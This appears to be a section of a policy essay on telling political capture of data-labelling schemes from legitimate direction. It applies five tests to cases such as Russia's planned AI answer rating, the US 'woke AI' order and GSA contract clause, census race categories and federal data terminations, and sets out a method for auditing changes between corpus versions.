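If 1% of removals were improper, a sample of 300 would include at least one improper removal about 95% of the time. The reader still has to recognise it, which is easier when the record gives a reason for every removal.

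### Keeping rival schemes alive

Because people disagree about who counts as unemployed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six measures. The widest adds people who have stopped looking for work and those who want full-time work but can only get part-time hours, and it is usually almost twice the official rate. Anyone who dislikes the official definition can use another, so the choice of official definition matters less.

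Training data needs more than this, because a reader can compare six unemployment rates but a developer trains a model on one mix. The custodian would still need a default scheme, but it should store labels separately from the documents so that other teams can attach their own labels to the same pool. It should also keep the documents that the default scheme rejects, except illegal material and personal data it has no right to hold. A fixed share of the budget, perhaps 5%, could pay two outside teams to maintain rival schemes and train small models on the resulting data. The law should protect these teams from fines like those Argentina imposed on its economists.

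Each party might adopt a scheme and switch the default after every election. Requiring the same approval for a switch as for any other change would slow this down but not prevent it. Rival schemes would also cost money in years without a dispute, when they might look like waste. But they have to exist before a dispute begins, because a team that starts relabelling a corpus after a minister has interfered with it will look partisan, and by then the original documents may be gone.

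## Telling political capture from legitimate direction

A government may properly tell the custodian of a public corpus to cover more farming or add a language. Political capture occurs when office-holders or a faction control a scheme for their own advantage, outside the procedure and purpose that justify it. For example, a minister who has the custodian relabel reports of the ministry's failures as "low quality" has captured that label. Outsiders may struggle to tell capture from legitimate direction, because in both cases somebody in power gave an instruction and a category changed.

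### Five tests

1. Did the custodian publish reasons, and do they fit the scheme's purpose? Anyone can check the claim that an old definition removed court reports. "The class no longer reflects our values" leaves nothing to check.
2. Did the custodian follow the procedure already in place? The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* asks agencies to document every change in advance and to seek public input on all but the most routine.
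3. Would the rule survive a change of government? Imagine the government's fiercest opponents applying the same words. Supporters who would object to the rule then should object to it now.
4. Does it bind the government's friends as well as its critics? Answering this takes a record of how officials have applied the rule, and to whom.
5. Can the people affected appeal, and do they ever win? In 2024 the Census Bureau dropped a change to its disability questions that might have cut the estimated disability rate by about 40%. Most of the 12,000 or more comments it had received raised concerns about the change, according to Michigan Public's *The Census Bureau is dropping a controversial proposal to change disability statistics* (2024).

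These tests can give conflicting results, and a reviewer shouldn't just count the passes. Officials who control a custodian can easily write plausible reasons and hold a consultation they mean to ignore. The fourth test is the hardest to fake because ruling against an ally means giving something up. But a reviewer can't apply it to a new rule, which has no enforcement record yet.

### Russia's rating and South Korea's test items

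Alexander Zhuravsky, who announced Russia's planned "rating of desirable and correct answers" for foreign models, justified it by saying that children trust AI too readily, ПРАЙМ reports. He cited research from the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, in which 14% of pupils in the sixth and seventh grades thought AI never makes mistakes, compared with 5% in the tenth and eleventh. From this he guessed that about half of the youngest pupils trust AI uncritically. Nobody had surveyed those pupils, and a straight line through his two figures would give about 26% for first grade.

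A rating is a poor answer to this reasonable worry, because a child who thinks a model never errs needs one that admits doubt, and a list of approved answers would make it sound surer. The plan also does badly on the third test, since nobody in the Kremlin would accept a rating drafted by the exiled opposition. Russian models would train on the same corpus as foreign ones, so in one sense the plan constrains the government's friends too. But it matters more whether the plan constrains the officials whom the answers describe, and a "correct" answer that embarrassed them would be a good sign. The president's office has announced no procedure or appeals process to assess. Promoting national values isn't capture by itself, as most states do it in schools, but so far nothing in the plan would prevent capture.

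In South Korea, SK Telecom's 10,000 or so red-teaming items also do poorly on the first and fifth tests, because their announcement cited no evidence that Koreans widely share the values in them and mentioned no way to appeal. This matters much less than in Russia because nobody has to use the items, and a critic can download them all and publish a corrected set. 최 reports that the ministry plans to release data from the competition's second round in the same way. If the ministry ever made funding or market access depend on good results on these items, it would need to justify them much better.

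### The American order against "woke AI"

The White House's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Models must be truthful and admit uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order also affects training, because a company that wants federal business has to decide what counts as ideological before it builds the model.

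Some of the order's reasons fit its purpose of reliable models. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which is a plain error. But its definition of DEI also includes "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can accurately explain what researchers mean by unconscious bias and how good the evidence for it is, so avoiding the concept would not make the model more reliable.

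OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) put the order into practice on 11 December, three weeks after the deadline. A long government shutdown that autumn may explain the delay. Agencies must ask vendors for their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask which outputs the vendor's filters restrict and how the model did on paired political questions. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Departments then wrote their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, set a mandatory purchasing policy in May.

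The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, spent most of 2026 drafting a standard clause. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares its first two drafts, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final one. The wording about ideology kept changing:

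| Text | Date | Wording about ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | July 2025 | No favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| OMB guidance | December 2025 | No favouring "ideological dogmas"; DEI not named |
| GSA's first draft | March 2026 | Names DEI again |
| GSA's second draft | June 2026 | No favouring "ideological dogmas"; DEI not named |
| GSA's final clause | October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity; the government may check for "unsolicited ideological content" |

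The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking is still to come, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A day later, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that complying with the White House directives was mandatory, and gave them template contract language they can adapt (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The order remains in force, so a company that sells one model to several departments may face the stricter wording in one contract and the milder wording in another.

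GSA did fairly well on procedure. It took two rounds of comments, held a public session and changed its text. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that a contractors' group had objected that its members often can't guarantee the neutrality of a model somebody else built. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its partners had called the neutrality terms poorly defined and open to political misuse. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), titled after one law professor's comment, reported that several of the clause's critics welcomed the final version.

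Dropping "such as DEI" helped on the third test, because a rule that names only one side's dogma can't be fair to both. But "unsolicited ideological content" is still undefined. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that ideological content could mean very different things to different people. A later administration could decide that doubts about climate policy are ideological, and the clause would let it suspend a model that produced them unprompted.

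The order does worst on the fourth test. In August 2025 more than 30 organisations asked OMB to keep Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, out of federal use because it broke the neutrality rule. Axios (2025) noted that most of them objected to many of the president's policies, so they were using his own order against a company whose founder had spent heavily on his election. GSA then made Grok available to every agency. Public Citizen (2025), one of the groups, wrote again in October, saying the White House science adviser had acknowledged in testimony that Grok's reported behaviour contradicted the order. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the government was still expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people.

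Hickok's organisation is among the complainants, and her examples, such as Grok's posts about a "white genocide" in South Africa, don't show that Grok is more biased than its rivals. But the order rests on three anecdotes about other models, so treating Grok equally would mean investigating it on similar evidence. An independent tester could settle much of this by asking every vendor's model the same paired political questions and publishing the results. OMB instead lets vendors supply their own test results. It also lets agencies decide whether the principles apply to models they build, though it expects similar documentation when they do.

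Vendors have some protection. The order gives them a reasonable period to fix a fault, and the final clause caps what they pay for removing a rejected model at 25% of the affected order's value. But the final clause also lets the government suspend a model's use "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem. The public has much less protection, since the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Hickok objects that users' complaints go to the vendor, which is true of the channel vendors must provide, but OMB also requires agencies to let their own staff report bad answers.

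GSA's clause, as now worded, is closer to legitimate direction than the order was. But even with the same wording, it will become a tool of political capture if officials enforce it only against companies they dislike.

### Was the 2024 race revision skewed?

American conservatives accuse the other side of capture too. Project 2025 warned that new race categories could produce data skewed towards progressive causes. In December 2025 the government's chief statistician, Mark Calabria, told a conference that he was reviewing how the 2024 revision was approved and was "not prejudging any particular outcome" (Michigan Public's *Trump official signals potential rollback of changes to census racial categories* (2025)). A new government is entitled to such a review. Meeta Anand, whose civil rights organisation supports the new categories, said that an honest review did not worry her.

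Some of the conservative case is about whether the state should sort people by race at all. That is a dispute about the scheme's purpose, which can be bad without anyone having captured the scheme. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Early (2026) argues against such sorting at length in *President Trump Can Stop Racial Profiling Immediately*, but he also makes specific complaints about the scheme. He says its code list has 6,676 detailed categories, and that those for American Indians and Alaska Natives average only 678 people each. He also mocks definitions based on the "original peoples" of a region, because peoples have displaced one another throughout human history.

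In his best example, he writes that the Census Bureau's editing rules move Brazilians into "Some other race", although 67% of them identify as Latino. This is a good reason to publish and review coding rules, but it is poor evidence of a progressive tilt, because a drafter who wanted to inflate the Latino count would have counted Brazilians as Latino. OMB also disappointed groups on the progressive side, such as Afro-Latino critics of the combined question.

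The revision therefore passes the first two tests easily. OMB's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) links to a notice that explains the changes, which followed field tests and a long consultation. In practice, the revision did not survive the change of government, but the third test is whether the wording would be fair if an opponent used it, and nothing in the list of seven categories depends on who is president.

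Its suspension does worse. When OMB postponed the deadline in September 2025, it said that the new standards remained in effect, and Calabria explained only later that the delay allowed time for a review. The Census Bureau went back to the 1997 categories the following May and cited OMB's delay, according to Talking Points Memo's *Has the Census Become a ‘Woke’ Tool of ‘Neo-Marxist Ideologies’?*, so readers could tell who had made the decision but not why. Early found that two of the Bureau's web pages on training people to use race data had disappeared after someone complained about them. He wondered whether this was carelessness or an attempt to hide something, and people with the opposite politics have asked the same about many other missing pages.

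### Signs in the data

dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* listed 375 losses of US federal data on 5 October 2026. Only 38 were whole datasets, and the rest were tools or parts of datasets that continue. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* explains the rules. The tracker counts collections that have ended, derived products that outsiders couldn't easily replace, and continuing products that have lost important fields. Each entry needs primary evidence, such as an agency's notice. Fifty state pages of one product count once, and data that an agency has fully restored doesn't count.

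This is much stricter than the count behind the widely repeated figure of 3,000 lost datasets, which came from the entry counter on Data.gov, the government's data catalogue. That counter once rose by 6,000 in a month and fell by 2,000 the next, probably because agencies were reorganising their websites.

Every administration ends some data collections, so 375 is not a count of abuses either. The tracker's team left out the discontinued figures for city economies because the agency had explained that publishing them forced it to withhold county data for privacy, and had provided a tool for rebuilding them. The team included a yearly survey of mink farms because it thought the survey still mattered to public health, as COVID had spread between mink and people. Others could reasonably call that ending routine, since the industry is shrinking. The number of whole datasets rose from 28 in July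 to 38 in October, which may partly reflect better searching.

An unexplained delay is often the earliest sign of trouble. The US energy statistics agency last published its report on petroleum storage capacity in May 2024. It promised the next one for May 2025, then June 2025, then summer 2026, and in February 2026 it replaced the date with "Discontinued". Monthly tables on immigration arrests and deportations stopped after 16 January 2025 without notice. A staff shortage could also delay a report, so a delay is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove political capture.

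A dataset can lose fields while the rest of it stays available. The public database of federal employees lost race and ethnicity in March 2025. The Household Pulse Survey lost its gender identity fields, even from past years' data. Those fields were back by May 2026, but the survey no longer asks about gender identity. A missing field can also make other data less useful. About 85,000 Black and 520,000 white Americans died of heart disease in 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data*. Without population counts by race, no one could tell from those figures that the death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans.

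When a custodian abolishes a class but keeps its items, it has to reclassify them, often as "other". The federal prison service stopped reporting inmates' gender identity overnight, and nobody had archived the report, so outsiders can't tell how the service reclassified those prisoners. An "other" category can also grow because the material itself has changed, so it helps to follow the same items from one version to the next.

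Changes to annotators' instructions are harder to see. A custodian or regulator can detect them by mixing the same 500 control items into the work every month. Suppose that between May and June, 52 of these items gain the label "toxic" and 12 lose it. Careless mistakes should add and remove the label about equally often. If they did, a split as uneven as 52 to 12 would occur less than once in a million trials, so something systematic must have changed, such as the instructions, the staff or the software.

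A harmful change may show none of these signs. In August 2025 the agriculture department announced the end of its survey of farm employers, whose wage figures had set the minimum pay for seasonal workers on H-2A visas. A farm workers' union would care more about this than about any silent edit. The procedure test may not help either, because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to seek comment before changing a survey substantially, but usually not before ending it. The Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* concludes that most of the recent cuts were probably legal under that act. Because the act requires so little, an agency's compliance with it is weak evidence of good faith.

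### Comparing two versions

Outsiders can find silent changes only if somebody kept the earlier version. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Harvard's law library copied 311,000 datasets from Data.gov (Library Innovation Lab's *Public Data Project*). This count isn't comparable with the tracker's 38 because Data.gov often lists each file of a survey separately. A single copy can show that a field has disappeared since January 2025, but dating the loss requires regular copies. In October 2025, the library's team began building a monitoring toolkit with dataindex.us (Library Innovation Lab (2026)).

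Library Innovation Lab's *Binoc* describes a free program that compares two copies of a dataset and lists the changes that the publisher didn't list. In its example, a table's columns have moved, which the program reports as clerical. A database file in the same release has three new rows but is still 12.0 kilobytes. Comparing file sizes would have missed the new rows, and comparing raw bytes would have flagged the clerical change to the columns. The program records what changed separately from whether it matters. Library Innovation Lab's *IR and changesets* notes that two users can therefore run the same comparison and get lists that disagree about what was important. An auditor should publish the full comparison as well as the summary.

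For a labelled training set, the comparison could go like this:

1. Save both versions with their definitions, annotators' instructions and code, and record a fingerprint of every file.
2. Match documents by a permanent identifier. Sort them into unchanged, edited, added and removed.
3. Compare the lists of fields and classes, and look for any that the custodian has renamed, merged or split.
4. Take the documents whose text was the same in both versions, or which have disappeared, and count where each old class went.
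5. Look for a published reason for every large movement. Send the custodian a list of those without one, and publish the reply.

Suppose that version 3 of a public corpus has 10,000 documents, and that nobody has edited their text. The fourth step gives this table:

| Class in version 3 | Documents | Removed in version 4 | Now "Other" | Now in a named class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour disputes | 500 | 150 | 280 | 70 |
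| Business | 2,000 | 40 | 20 | 1,940 |
| Other | 300 | 6 | 294 | 0 |
| All remaining classes | 7,200 | 144 | 36 | 7,020 |

Only 3.4% of the documents have gone, and if the custodian added 340 new ones, the total would not even change. But the removals are very uneven. If $r_k$ of the $n_k$ documents in class $k$ have gone, and $r$ of all $n$ documents, the class's removal rate relative to the rest is

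$$R_k = \frac{r_k/n_k}{(r-r_k)/(n-n_k)}$$

For labour disputes, this ratio is $0.30/0.02 = 15$. The residual category has grown from 300 documents to 630, and 280 of the 336 documents that moved into it came from labour disputes.

None of this proves capture. Most of the 150 missing pages might come from a single newspaper that withdrew its permission, which the auditor could check from the pages' addresses. The 280 that moved are harder to explain innocently, because their text is still in the corpus and somebody decided that it should no longer have a named category. There should be a dated record of that decision, with a reason. The auditor can apply the five tests to that record, but if there isn't one, the change has already failed the first test.

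### Do the tests assume liberal democracy?

A critic could object that these tests only measure whether a government behaves like a liberal democracy, because appeals, published reasons and above all changes of government belong to one political tradition. A state that regards moral guidance as part of its job would then fail the tests whatever categories it chose.

The critic is right that the third test depends on the assumptions that power changes hands and that rules should be fair to rivals. A reviewer can relax these assumptions by asking whether officials would accept the rule if their own successors imposed it, since even a one-party state has successors. The other tests require fewer assumptions. For example, China's standards committee took public comments on its draft AI safety standard.

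A religious state could openly enact a scheme that favours its faith, give that as its reason, apply the scheme to ministers' own writings and let authors appeal. The scheme would pass four of the five tests, even if liberals disliked the result. A health ministry in a liberal democracy would fail nearly all of them if it quietly deleted accurate reports of a vaccine's side effects to avoid criticism.

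The idea of capture assumes that what benefits office-holders can differ from a scheme's public purpose. Someone who believes that the rulers' interest is the public interest will reject the idea, and no test will persuade them. Reviewers should state this assumption. They should also avoid calling a scheme captured merely because they dislike its values, which they can criticise on other grounds.

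### Private developers

Private developers make far more of these choices than any ministry, mostly without having to explain them. Hickok quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5's training data, which mentions only public internet data, material from partners, and material from users and trainers. xAI first released Grok 4 without any such document. A company can change its definition of "toxic" at any time without telling anyone. If only public custodians have to publish, consult and hear appeals, developers may prefer private data, and more of the sorting will happen out of public view.

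The usual reply is that a company, unlike a state, can't force anyone to accept its categories. This is a good reply when models differ, because a customer who dislikes one can use another, whereas Russia's rating would apply to every foreign model officially offered there. But the three models that Ceron and colleagues studied had all learned from corpora with the same political lean, so switching between them would not have helped someone who objected to that lean.

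The American order grew partly out of a private company's choice. The order's example of altered historical figures matches images from Google's Gemini, which Google had tuned to show a range of people without making an exception for historical requests. Google did not have to announce that choice in advance, and users discovered it from the images in February 2024.

Asking more of large private developers makes more sense than asking less of public bodies. Developers don't need a public consultation on every spam rule, but they could publish the definitions of their most contested classes, log changes and answer people whose pages they exclude. Governments can ask for some of this when they buy AI systems. GSA's clause already requires vendors to report within seven days any change that materially increases a model's bias. OMB's guidance lets agencies ask what a vendor changed to satisfy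 another government's rules, but Hickok points out that it doesn't include a request for the sources of the training data.

Outsiders can't compare two versions of a private corpus, but they can ask two versions of the model the same few hundred questions and look for subjects on which its answers have changed. This would show that the model's values had changed but not why. The cause might be a new filter, different fine-tuning or an edited system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model).
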